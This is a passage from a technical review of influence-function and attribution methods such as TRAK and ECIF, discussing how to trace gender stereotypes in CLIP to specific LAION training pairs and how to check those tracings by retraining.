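| Similarity search | One embedding per image and caption | Similar pairs taught the match | Removing 400 pairs cut similarity by 0.11 |
| TracIn | Gradients at several checkpoints | Products of gradients add up to influence | No significant effect from removing 400 pairs |
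| TRAK | Several models or checkpoints, and a projected gradient per pair | The network is nearly linear, and a pair's own terms are enough | Removing 400 pairs cut similarity by 0.36 |
| ECIF | Gradients, an approximate inverse Hessian and batch records | First-order estimates hold for both roles | Accuracy within 0.5 points of retraining on four small datasets |

TRAK has the best evidence for finding the pairs behind a particular match, while ECIF describes the loss more faithfully. Neither method's results concern social bias. TRAK's MS COCO test measured single image-caption matches, and the ECIF tests measured accuracy and mislabelled examples. A group-level bias is a difference between many similarities, and its causes may be spread over far more pairs than the causes of a single match.

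Similarity search remains useful for producing a first list of pairs, provided that someone then checks the list by another method. It would also be the natural baseline in a tracing study. If removing the pairs with the highest influence scores weakened an association no more than removing the nearest neighbours did, there would be little reason to compute gradients.

### Newer methods

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address parts of these problems. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2025) starts from a more general definition of influence in robust statistics, which does not require one loss term per example. Its method applies to contrastive and ranking losses, both of which depend on several examples at once. One way to apply this approach to a CLIP batch is to subtract the gradient of the loss without the pair from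 the gradient with it. The negative term for each wrong match is then the exact $-\log(1-p)$, so confusing matches get their full weight. For the nurse caption and the man's photo, the resulting gradient is $1/(1 - 0.359)$, or 1.56, times that of ECIF's first-order term.

Other work reduces the computation needed. *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how approximations of the Hessian made influence functions workable for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Extending Kernel Trick to Influence Functions* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) rewrites the calculation so that the computation grows with the number of training examples instead of the number of weights. This helps when a large model is fine-tuned on a small dataset, but it would help much less with LAION-400M, which has about as many pairs as a large CLIP model has weights.

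Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, combine the speed of similarity search with the scores of a slower attribution method. The slower method is based on unlearning, and estimates influence by making a trained model forget something. They use its scores to train an embedding space in which the images it ranks as influential lie close together, so that a search takes seconds. They tested this on image generators, including Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION. A version for CLIP would need reliable scores from the slower method to learn from, and the embeddings would inherit any systematic error in those scores.

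*Concept Influence* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how training examples influence a concept in the model rather than a single output. In language models, the examples that influence methods rank highest often just share words with the test input. The method therefore replaces the output's gradient with the gradient of a direction inside the model that represents the concept. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, can find this direction, for example. CLIP's embeddings also contain such directions, so a similar change might let researchers trace "nurse" across many photographs at once instead of one at a time.

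## From one matched pair to a bias between groups

Researchers have so far used attribution on CLIP to explain single matches and classification errors. A stereotype involves many matches, and it comes from training pairs that widen the gap between a word's average similarity to photographs of women and its average similarity to photographs of men. Researchers can find these pairs by replacing the single similarity in the influence formula with this measure of bias. The clearest precedent is in word embeddings, where retraining takes little enough compute that researchers can check the formula's predictions.

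### Deleting articles from a text corpus

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, studied GloVe, a program that counts how often words occur near each other and then fits the embeddings to these counts. They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), using eight science words such as "physics", eight arts words such as "poetry", eight male words and eight female words. For a science or arts word $c$, let $g(c)$ be its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. The bias is

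$$B = \frac{\bar{g}_{\text{science}} - \bar{g}_{\text{arts}}}{\sigma_g},$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of $g$ over all sixteen words. This has the same form as $d(c)$, with words in place of photographs.

The two corpora were 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The average bias was 0.96 in the first and 1.14 in the second, so science words were closer to male words in both. The bias varied between training runs on the same text, with standard deviations of 0.15 for Wikipedia and 0.12 for the *Times*.

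Brunet and colleagues define an article's contribution as the bias of the original embedding minus the bias after deleting the article. A positive value therefore means that deletion lowers the bias, the opposite of the sign convention for $\Delta f_m$. Retraining once per article was out of the question, and so was the full influence function, because the *New York Times* embedding has about 86 million parameters. They simplified the problem by letting only the main vector of each word change and treating all other parameters as fixed. Each word $i$ then has a small least-squares problem of its own. If $X$ holds the co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus and $X^{(k)}$ those of article $k$, the new vector is

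$$\tilde{w}_i \approx w_i - H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla \ell_i(X - X^{(k)}) - \nabla \ell_i(X)\right],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss for word $i$ and $H_i$ its Hessian, which has only 200 rows and columns. The method updates the test words that occur in the article, at most 32 of them, and computes $B$ again.

### Predicted and measured changes

Brunet and colleagues could not confirm the estimate for a single article by retraining, because the bias varies too much between training runs. Even the most influential article in the *New York Times* corpus had an estimated effect of only about half a percent. They deleted sets of articles instead. For each corpus and each of two tests (the other compared musical instruments and weapons), they made five sets from the articles that most raised the bias and five from those that most lowered it. The sets had 10 to 1,000 articles for Wikipedia and 100 to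 10,000 for the *New York Times*. They trained five new embeddings without each set, and did the same for 36 random sets.

The squared correlation between predicted and measured bias was very high, between 0.986 and 0.997 in the four configurations. But each figure comes from only ten sets, chosen to push the bias far in one direction or the other, which made a high correlation easier to reach than it would be for typical articles. The method also underestimated the change when a deletion reversed the bias, although the ranking of the sets stayed the same. The comparison with random sets is stronger evidence. Of the 40 targeted sets, 38 changed the bias significantly at the 5% level, compared with only 2 of the 36 random sets, which is about what chance would produce.

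Brunet and colleagues also tested whether simple counting would have been enough. Their baseline computed the bias directly from a table of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict, then looked for the articles whose deletion changed this figure most. These are the changes in the science and arts bias after retraining on Wikipedia without the chosen articles:

| Articles deleted | Chosen by counting | Chosen by influence |
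|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A fall of more than 100% means the bias reversed. Counting found relevant articles, but influence found much better ones. This is encouraging for CLIP, where co-occurrence counts predict gender bias fairly well but don't identify which pairs produce it.

Deleting the 10,000 *New York Times* articles that most raised the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, also lowered the bias in word2vec, another embedding program, which learns by predicting words from their neighbours. Its bias fell from 1.35 to 0.11, and its score on a standard test of word analogies did not change significantly. Influential pairs found with a small CLIP model might likewise be useful to remove from the training data of a larger one. This needs testing, because a larger LAION dataset moved the "criminal" rates of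 large and small OpenCLIP models in opposite directions.

### The content of the influential articles

The effects of most of the 50 most influential *New York Times* articles made sense to a reader. Obituaries of male astronomers raised the bias, and an article on the obstacles women face in astronomy lowered it. But an events guide that mentioned an astronomy evening held by a women's science group raised it. Some influential articles contained some of the test's male or female words but only synonyms of its science or arts words, so a search for articles that mention both "physics" and "he" would have missed them.

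Astronomy appeared so often because "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists, and the embeddings of rare words change most when the corpus changes. Across the test words, the logarithm of a word's frequency explained 83% of the variation in how far deletions shifted its embedding. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that this makes WEAT easy to manipulate and helps explain how deleting 0.07% of the articles could reverse the measured bias. A reversal like this is weak evidence that the wider stereotype about women and science has gone.

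They did find a matching change when they projected the science and arts words onto a line from female to male. But they built this line from the same gender words, so this match doesn't settle the question. A test with science words they hadn't used to choose the articles would be more convincing. For CLIP, the equivalent test would choose pairs by their influence on "nurse" and then also measure the effect on "midwife" or "carer".

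### Reweighting and unlearning

*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) uses these scores to reweight articles instead of deleting them. The method slightly lowers the word counts from articles that increase the bias and slightly raises the counts from those that reduce it, in proportion to each article's estimated contribution. On the Simple English Wikipedia, the science and arts bias fell from 0.577 to 0.461, and the instruments and weapons bias from 1.04 to 0.964.

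These falls of 20% and 7% are modest. McGovern calculated them from vectors she had updated with the approximation, without retraining on the reweighted counts, so they are not an independent check of the scores. Her starting values are also puzzling, because Brunet and colleagues measured 0.957 and 0.108 with the same number of articles and embedding size, and the second value differs from hers by more than four of their standard deviations. McGovern does not explain the difference.

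Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, applied the idea to classifiers. They measure bias by changing a person's gender, or another attribute, while keeping everything else the same, and averaging the absolute change in the model's prediction. They then put this measure into the influence formula and score every training example. To offset the examples that raise the bias most, they adjust the trained weights in one step, as if those examples had never been there. (They describe their score as the effect of removing an example, but its sign is the one for giving the example more weight.)

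The simplest test used coloured images of the digits 3 and 8. In the training data, each digit nearly always had its own colour, so the classifier learned to rely on colour. Offsetting the most harmful training images raised accuracy from 65% to 91% and lowered the bias from 0.37 to 0.12. The harmful images were correctly labelled digits in their usual colours, so nobody inspecting the images one at a time would have picked them out. The most helpful images were the few digits in the other digit's colour.

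For their results on faces, Chen and colleagues used a second version of the method, which adjusts the model with a small set of outside examples, each paired with a similar example of the opposite gender. With 200 examples, the bias of a hair-colour classifier fell from 0.42 to 0.07, and accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 47% to 87%. This version is useful for repairing a model, but it does not trace the bias to training images.

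### The gradient of $d(c)$

The same substitution works for CLIP. Let $G = \bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_M$ be the average gap, so that $d = G/\sigma$. Differentiating with respect to the model's weights gives

$$\nabla d = \frac{\nabla G - d\,\nabla\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

The effect of removing pair $m$ is then approximately

$$\Delta d_m \approx \nabla d^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m .$$

A researcher computes $H^{-1}\nabla d$ once for each word and set of photographs, then multiplies the result by the gradient of every training pair. The number of photographs in the test therefore hardly affects the compute needed to score each training pair.

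Because of the $\nabla\sigma$ term, a pair that strengthens the link between "nurse" and some photographs of women can look as if it reduces the bias. In the earlier "nurse" example, where $d$ was 1.60, raising the highest similarity to a woman's photograph from 0.260 to 0.261 widens the average gap but slightly lowers $d$, because the spread grows proportionally faster than the gap. When the two groups are the same size, this happens for photographs of women whose similarity is more than about $2/d$ standard deviations above the overall mean. That threshold is four standard deviations when $d$ is 0.5, which is rare, but only 1.25 when $d$ is 1.6.

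Tracing the gap $G$ avoids this problem. It also suits additive methods such as TRAK when the output is a similarity, because a pair's score for the gap is its average score over the photographs of women minus its average score over the photographs of men.

### Three pairs and two weights

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the scores behave. It has two weights and three training pairs, and it leaves out each pair's role as a wrong answer for the others. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 2 and 1, and the gradient of the bias is (0.4, −0.2), so $H^{-1}\nabla d$ = (0.4/2, −0.2/1) = (0.2, −0.2). For the first pair, the estimated change is 0.2 × (−0.5) + (−0.2) × 0.1 = −0.12.

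| Pair | Gradient of its loss | Change in bias if removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.12 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.3) | +0.10 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.2) | +0.02 |

Removing pair 1 would weaken the bias, while removing either of the others would strengthen it. The three changes add up to zero because the pairs' gradients cancel at the minimum of the loss. The same holds for any number of pairs, so at an exact minimum the scores can't all have the same sign. Some pairs reduce the bias, and deleting them would make it worse.

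The scores of all pairs add up to zero even when $d$ is 1.60, so they are not shares of the bias, and a statement such as "these pairs account for 30% of the bias" has no meaning in this framework. A researcher can only estimate how much the bias would change if particular pairs were removed. With three pairs, that estimate would be poor, because each removal takes away a large part of the data.

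The cancellation is not exact in a real CLIP model, because training usually stops short of the minimum and the terms ECIF adds for a pair's role as a wrong answer need not cancel. Even so, a pair's influence score cannot be read as its share of a total.

### Differences between CLIP and word embeddings

GloVe stores a separate vector for each word, so in Brunet and colleagues' approximation an article affects only the vectors of the words it contains. CLIP embeds all text with one encoder and all images with another. A pair that contains neither the word "nurse" nor a picture of a person can still change weights used to embed them, so any pair in the dataset could contribute to the bias.

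Removing a pair can also raise the bias through one encoder and lower it through the other. Suppose the first weight in the toy model belongs to the text encoder and the second to the image encoder. Removing pair 3 then changes the bias by +0.06 through the text encoder and −0.04 through the image encoder. The total is only +0.02, so the pair looks unimportant even though its effect through each encoder is larger. Reporting the two effects separately would show this. In a real model, the split would be approximate, because the Hessian also has entries that connect the encoders.

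The mathematics is also less secure for CLIP. Once Brunet and colleagues fix the other parameters, each word's loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. CLIP's loss does not have this shape. Chen and colleagues repeat an argument that influence scores remain informative away from a minimum. If the model takes one corrective step, part of the step is the same whichever example is removed, and only the rest depends on the example, so the ranking of examples does not change. But retraining takes many thousands of steps from a new starting point. In Chen and colleagues' own tests on coloured digits, adjusting two layers of a small network gave 74% accuracy, while adjusting three gave only 61%. They suspect the drop reflects poor influence estimates in deeper networks, and CLIP's encoders have a dozen layers or more.

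An association is harder to spot in a caption than in a newspaper article. An article that links men with science usually contains words for both, but in an image-text pair the gender is often visible only in the photograph. For example, a picture of a woman in uniform captioned "Our team on the night shift" may strengthen the association between women and "nurse", although the caption mentions neither. If that pair appears near the top of a ranking, a reader can't tell whether the woman's face, the uniform or the words put it there.

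A method from *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) could help with this. It divides a training example's influence among learned concepts, then locates each concept in the phrases and image regions where it appears. The paper tests the method on Qwen and Gemma, which generate text about images, with tasks such as captioning and reading chest X-rays. Removing the image changed the ranking of influential training examples so much that in one case its rank correlation with the original was −0.80. The ranking of concepts was more stable, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The paper does not apply the method to CLIP, but the result suggests that attribution based on captions alone could select quite different pairs than attribution that also uses the images.

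Harmless-looking pairs may also rank high because a stereotype can have many small causes. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that a single training example rarely explained a language model's bias. For most biased prompts, no example stood out, and the cause was more likely spread across many. If the same is true of CLIP, the top of the ranking might consist of ordinary photographs of nurses, and only retraining could show whether they matter.

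### The full sequence on classifiers, and the gap for CLIP

The closest study on images, *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024), scored training images, removed some and retrained. One classifier learned to tell young faces from old ones in data where young women and old men outnumbered old women and young men by four to one. It was right on only 56.7% of faces in the group where it did worst.

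They computed TRAK scores for a set of validation images, averaged them within each group, and gave more weight to groups with a higher loss. They then removed every training image whose combined score was negative, which meant the image harmed these groups. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose to 75.6%. Removing about 10,000 of the 50,000 images was enough to correct the classifier, whereas balancing the groups would have required removing 30,000. Removing the same number of images at random worked less well, so the gain did not come from the smaller dataset.

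This is good evidence that group-level attribution can guide removal in an image model. But many of the images with the worst scores had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair labelled as grey, so part of the gain probably came from cleaning the data. If CLIP learned a stereotype from accurate captions, there would be no such errors to remove. Association is also harder to target than accuracy, because there is no correct similarity between a face and the word "nurse" in the way that there is a recorded age for a face.

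Six searches of a large preprint archive in October 2026 returned no study that attributes a social bias in CLIP to individual image-text pairs and then retrains the model without them. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such a study could exist elsewhere.

Each of the closest studies leaves out a step. Girrbach and colleagues connect caption counts to CLIP's bias but do not score or remove pairs. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) finds the parts of the image encoder that carry unwanted associations and corrects them there, and *SANER* (2024) neutralises social attributes in CLIP's features. Neither changes the training data. For language models, *Rewriting History* (2025) does change the data, by swapping gendered pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. This reduced gender bias in models of two sizes, but *Rewriting History* selected the documents by their words rather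 than by influence scores.

A small version of the missing study looks feasible. In their TRAK experiment on MS COCO, Park and colleagues already scored training pairs for their effect on single matches, removed pairs and retrained the model. Scoring pairs for their effect on the average gap between groups for a word such as "nurse" would need little extra computation. The study would work only if a model trained on so few pairs shows a bias stable enough to measure.

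## Running attribution on hundreds of millions of pairs and checking the result

Scoring every pair in LAION-400M takes a lot of compute but is possible. Checking the scores by repeating the MS COCO test there would take far more compute than most research groups have. MS COCO has about 118,000 training images, and LAION-400M has some 3,500 times as many. A training run of 100 passes over MS COCO processes about 12 million examples, while the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model for LAION-400M trained on about 13 billion. The 1,000 such runs needed to test TRAK on MS COCO at one removal size would therefore process about as many examples in total as a single run on LAION-400M.

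### Storing 400 million gradients

TRAK needs a projected gradient for every training pair. With 4,096 numbers per gradient and two bytes per number, 400 million pairs take up

$$4 \times 10^{8} \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 3.3 \text{ terabytes},$$

which fits on a few ordinary disks. Without the projection, the gradients of a model with 100 million weights would take 80 petabytes.

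Storage grows quickly when a method uses several models or checkpoints. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues ran TRAK on an image generator trained on MS COCO and needed 290 GB, compared with 19 GB for the images themselves. They projected each gradient to 16,384 numbers and, judging by the total, stored dozens of gradients per image. At the same size per image, LAION-400M would need almost a petabyte.

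Computing the gradients requires additional resources. The random matrix used to project them has 100 million rows and 4,096 columns. At two bytes per entry, it would take up 820 GB, so a program has to generate it in pieces. Park and colleagues wrote an optimised program for the projection.

Researchers can avoid most of the storage if they choose the bias measure in advance, such as the gap in similarity to "nurse" between photographs of women and photographs of men. A first pass over the data adds up the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, and a second computes each pair's score and discards the gradient. The scores take only 1.6 GB per model at four bytes each, but the program must compute every gradient twice, and testing a new word requires another pass.

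### What a shortlist misses

Scoring only the pairs most likely to matter also saves computation. For each image made by Stable Diffusion, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues retrieved the 100,000 nearest neighbours in LAION-400M from an index of CLIP embeddings. They then ranked these candidates with AbU+, their slower unlearning method, which makes the model unlearn the generated image and scores each training image by how much the model's loss on it rises.

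Ranking 100,000 candidates for a single generated image took 15 GPU-hours. At that rate, ranking all 400 million would take 60,000 GPU-hours, or nearly seven years on one GPU. CLIP should need less compute because an image generator has to process each training image at several noise levels.

They tested the shortlist on MS COCO by removing the highest-ranked images and retraining. With 500 images removed, a shortlist of 10,000 worked as well as a ranking of the full dataset. With 4,000 removed, the loss on the target rose by 0.0097 with the shortlist and 0.0107 with the full ranking, so the shortlist may have missed some influential images. The test is weak evidence that the larger search misses little, because the test shortlist covered 8.5% of MS COCO, while the 100,000-pair shortlist covers only 0.025% of LAION-400M.

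The shortlist could leave out several kinds of pairs that contribute to a social bias. A search for images similar to a photograph of a female nurse may miss the images of male doctors whose captions help to separate "nurse" from men, as well as pairs that link women with uniforms or hospital wards without mentioning nurses. The largest loss could come from pairs with tiny effects. Suppose each of the 100,000 shortlisted pairs strengthens the association by 1,000 units, and 200 million other pairs strengthen it by one unit each. The shortlisted pairs add up to 100 million units and the others to 200 million, even though none of the others looks important individually.

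Scoring a random sample of pairs from outside the shortlist would help detect this. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues used random images from outside the shortlist to train their fast search, but gave them the worst rank without scoring them. This improved the search on MS COCO, but it assumes that distant images have no influence. They acknowledge that their method keeps only the order of the images, so it doesn't show whether influence is concentrated in a few images or spread across many. They also could not confirm the Stable Diffusion rankings by retraining.

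### Images that have disappeared

A researcher can compute a pair's gradient only if its image is still available. The 2022 copy of LAION-400M that Girrbach and colleagues used was 90.7% complete, but Dominguez-Catena and colleagues could retrieve only 46% of their LAION-5B sample for their 2026 study (45% of the English part and 47% of the multilingual part). That loss doesn't include the links LAION had removed before the re-release. Because the two figures come from different datasets, they don't give a rate of decay. If LAION-400M's links have survived at the lower rate, someone downloading it today would get about 190 million of its 413 million pairs.

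If pairs were lost at random, about 540 of the 1,000 most influential pairs would be missing, and lower-ranked ones would take their places. The TRAK scores of the remaining pairs would also be about 2.2 times as large as with the full data, because $\Phi^\top\Phi$ would be about 46% as large and its inverse about 2.2 times as large. This would not change their order.

Non-random losses would distort the attribution more. If images disappear faster from pornographic sites than from online shops, researchers could wrongly trace a sexualised association to shop pictures because the more influential pairs are gone. They can check for this by comparing the captions of missing and available pairs, since LAION's lists still contain the text.

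Missing images also rule out an exact retraining test of an older OpenCLIP model, unless someone kept the original data. A researcher could instead save a copy of the remaining images and their captions, then use it to train a new baseline, score the training pairs, and retrain without some of them. This would trace the new model's bias, but the findings would apply to the older model only to the extent that both models learned the same association from the same kinds of pairs.

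### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues evaluate attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the scores predict the results of training on different subsets. They draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data and train a model on each. For target $z$, let $f(z; \theta^\star(S_j))$ be the output of the model trained on $S_j$, and let $\tau_i$ be the attribution score of example $i$. The predicted output is the sum of the scores in the subset:

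$$g_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i .$$

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(z;\theta^\star(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\; \{g_j\}_{j=1}^m\big).$$

The LDS is 1 if the scores put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are useless. Suppose the predicted outputs for four subsets are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and the measured outputs are 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The scores swap the first two subsets, so the LDS is 0.8.

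For each dataset, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and trained five models on each subset to average out differences between training runs. Using 100 independently trained models, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 on CIFAR-10. Even on these small labelled photographs, its predicted ranking of the subsets was only moderately close to the measured one.

The same test for CLIP on LAION-400M would take 500 half-length runs, and the result could be uninformative for associations that depend on many pairs. If an association depends on 400 equally important pairs, a random half of the data contains about 200 of them, with a standard deviation of 10, or 5%. If it depends on 100,000 such pairs, a random half contains about 50,000, with a standard deviation of 158, or 0.3%. Models trained on different halves would then learn almost the same association, and most of the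 differences between them would come from the random seed, so the LDS could be low even if the scores were right. A better test for such an association would use subsets chosen to contain different shares of the relevant pairs.

### Agreement between seeds and checkpoints

A check that takes less compute is to run the attribution on two models trained with different random seeds and compare the highest-ranked pairs. Two random lists of 10,000 pairs from LAION-400M would share 0.25 pairs on average, so almost any overlap is more than chance would produce. It is more useful to compare this overlap with the overlap for an unrelated word. If the two lists for "nurse" overlap no more with each other than with the list for "bicycle", the method is mostly finding pairs that rank high for any target.

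TRAK loses little accuracy when it uses checkpoints in place of separate models. When Park and colleagues used 100 checkpoints from five training runs, the LDS fell from 0.355 to 0.329. Models stopped early were much less useful. In a test with a smaller projection, the LDS was 0.100 after one pass over the data and 0.308 after 25. Checkpoints from the same run share a starting point and an order of training examples, so even when they agree, the results still need to be compared across seeds.

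Agreement between runs does not show that an attribution is accurate either, because a similarity search with a fixed embedding returns the same list every time, whether or not the pairs on it influenced the model.

### Controls for removal

A removal test needs a control with randomly chosen pairs and one with similar pairs. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues did such a test on MS COCO with 110 generated images as targets. For each target, they removed the training images that a method ranked highest, retrained the image generator from scratch, and measured how much its loss on the target rose. These are the average increases, in thousandths:

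| Images chosen by | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Similarity of CLIP image embeddings | 4.18 | 6.44 |
| Similarity of DINO image embeddings | 4.76 | 8.06 |
| TRAK | 5.18 | 7.05 |
| AbU+ | 5.83 | 10.70 |

Removing 4,000 random images raised the loss no more than removing 500 did, so the increase probably comes from retraining itself. Without the random control, it would look like an effect of the removed images.

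The result also depends on the choice of similarity control. TRAK did better than CLIP similarity at both sizes, but with 4,000 images removed it did worse than similarity in DINO, a model trained on images without captions. When Park and colleagues tested TRAK on CLIP models, they used only CLIP's own embeddings for the similarity control. TRAK led by a large margin, but a stronger control might have narrowed it.

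For a bias study, the second control should remove pairs that match the attributed pairs in content. If the attributed pairs are mostly pictures of women with "nurse" in the caption, the control should remove the same number of other such pairs. This would show whether the influence scores add anything to a search by word and gender.

### Unusual pairs and memorisation

An attributed list is a sign of failure if it mostly repeats the nearest neighbours, which a simple search could have found, or if it is full of strange pairs that the model matches poorly. The factor $1 - p_i$ in TRAK's formula favours such pairs. If their gradients were equally relevant, a wrongly captioned pair with a matching probability of 0.02 would score almost 20 times as high as an ordinary pair with a probability of 0.95. If the same odd pairs appear for "nurse", "pilot" and "bicycle", their rank provides little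 information about gender.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, studied which pairs leave individual traces in CLIP. They first define an alignment score for a pair. It is the similarity of the image to its own caption, minus the image's average similarity to unrelated captions and the caption's average similarity to unrelated images. If $f$ is a model trained with the pair and $g$ a model trained without it, the pair's memorisation is

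$$\mathrm{CLIPMem} = A(f) - A(g),$$

where $A$ is the alignment score. Subtracting $A(g)$ is important because a model can match an easy pair well without having seen it.

The researchers left out groups of pairs, because training a separate model without each pair would have taken too much computation. For a model trained on MS COCO, the average score of 5,000 test pairs was 0.438. They then shuffled the captions of 500 of these pairs and trained again. The wrongly captioned pairs averaged 0.586, while the other 4,500 averaged 0.440. In the unaltered data, pairs with wrong or imprecise captions also had the highest scores, followed by unusual images. Simple images with accurate captions had low scores.

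This makes sense if ordinary pairs are interchangeable. If one photograph of a nurse captioned "nurse" were removed, CLIP could still learn the match from thousands of similar pairs. But it can learn a wrong caption for a particular photograph only from the pair that contains it. A method that looks for pairs with a large individual effect on the model will therefore tend to find mislabeled and unusual ones, even if the model learned the stereotype from ordinary pairs.

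Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues also removed the most memorised pairs and retrained, using the removal of random pairs and of pairs with low CLIP similarity as controls. They measured the ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings. Removing up to 100 memorised pairs from MS COCO improved accuracy. Somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, accuracy fell below that of random removal, probably because the removals had begun to include unusual but useful images instead of wrong captions. A bias study that removed pairs by memorisation might similarly improve the model overall but leave the stereotype unchanged.

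These models were trained on small datasets repeated up to 100 times, which gives each pair more chance to influence the model than a pair in LAION has. The researchers report the same pattern in models trained on each pair only once, so repetition alone does not explain it.

### Tracing the ability to read text

Researchers have traced at least one non-social association in CLIP to training pairs whose captions repeat words visible in the image. CLIP often matches an image to a caption because words from the caption appear in the image, as on a book cover or poster. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this behaviour in LAION-2B. They ran a text-recognition program on 1.99 billion images and compared the words it found with the captions. The program found text in 55% of the images, and in 664 million pairs, a third of the total,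 the image and caption shared at least one word.

They then tested whether these words affected the similarity scores of OpenAI's CLIP. Painting over the shared words lowered the average similarity from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over similar areas in random places lowered it only to 0.334, so losing part of the picture explains little of the drop. LAION's similarity filter used OpenAI's CLIP, so it favoured images with their captions written on them.

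To test the effect of these pairs on training, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of 3 million and 12 million pairs. They measured how well the models read text by comparing words with pictures of those words on a blank background. Models trained only on images containing text were best at this task but did badly at ordinary recognition. With 12 million pairs and a ViT-B encoder, their ImageNet accuracy was 12.9%, compared with 31.4% for a random subset and 37.0% for images without text.

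Another comparison separates the effect of text in the image from the effect of captions that repeat it. Training on 3 million pairs whose images all contained text, but whose captions never repeated it, gave an ImageNet accuracy of 13.2%, about the same as training on a random subset of that size (13.1%). Accuracy fell to 2.9% when at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image. The repeated words therefore caused most of the loss in ordinary recognition. Text reading did not keep improving as the share of repeated words rose, perhaps because the captions with the highest shares were short.

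Finally, they trained a model on 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text. Its average similarity between words and images of those words in written form was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model and 0.368 for an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs from DataComp scored 0.268. But the researchers also selected pairs with high CLIP similarity and attractive images, and removed near-duplicates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing text.

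This is good evidence that the selected pairs teach CLIP to read. The study found them without influence scores, by identifying a pattern among the pairs with the highest similarity and turning it into a rule that a program could apply to the whole dataset. It then tested the rule by training.

### Why ordinary stereotypes are harder to trace

The captions that taught CLIP to read text make up a third of the dataset, so an association can be traceable even if it depends on a huge number of pairs. Tracing was easier there because a simple rule could identify the captions and CLIP could learn to recognise objects without them. A rule for the nurse stereotype could use the labels of Girrbach and colleagues to select pairs with "nurse" in the caption and a woman in the image. But these pairs also teach CLIP what nurses look like, and the rule would miss pairs that strengthen the association indirectly.

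Other harmful associations may be concentrated in fewer pairs, and influence scores are most likely to help with these. For example, if a person's name appears in only a few hundred captions, many of them from pornographic pages, removing the pairs from those pages could greatly change what CLIP associates with the name.

Even correct attribution scores are hard to confirm when a stereotype is spread across many pairs. Suppose removing 100,000 pairs would close a gap in similarity of 0.03, with each pair contributing equally. Removing 400 of them, as in the MS COCO test of TRAK, would reduce the gap by 0.00012. If the gap varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.002, a study would need about 4,400 runs with the pairs and as many without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Removing 20,000 pairs would reduce the gap by 0.006, which a handful of runs could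 detect.

Such associations are therefore easier to study in groups of pairs. If the random error in one pair's influence score is 100 times the true value, a ranking of individual pairs is nearly useless. Averaging over 100,000 similar pairs reduces the error to about a third of the true value, if the errors are independent. A researcher could compare the average score for pictures of female nurses with the average for pictures of empty hospital wards. Averaging does not remove errors that all the scores share, and the influence formula becomes less reliable as the group to be removed from the training data gets larger.

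## Removing or rebalancing pairs and training again

Researchers have removed large groups of image-text pairs from CLIP's training data and trained new models on the rest. They chose the pairs by labels such as gender and occupation, or by how similar the images were, rather than by influence scores. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether changing the data reduces demographic bias.

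In the largest of them, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models. Each model was trained on one billion pairs from the English part of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images and texts. They used two encoder sizes, with about 30 million and 100 million parameters, and three random seeds for each setup. A typical run took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's TPU v2 chips.

### How M4 chooses pairs

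Their balancing algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), needs gender and occupation labels for every pair. The researchers got these by running a classifier on each image and searching each caption for certain words. They kept the image and caption labels separate because merging them can hide a bias. In their example, four pairs show a group and four do not. If a label counts when either the image or the caption has it, two pairs in each half have the label, so the data look balanced. If only the images count, two of the four pairs with the group have the label and none of the others do.

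M4 gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and a maximum $Q$. As in the definitions of representation and association bias, let $s_k$ be 1 if a pair shows group $k$, $\pi_k$ the group's target share, and $y_r$ 1 if label $r$ applies. The weights should satisfy

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

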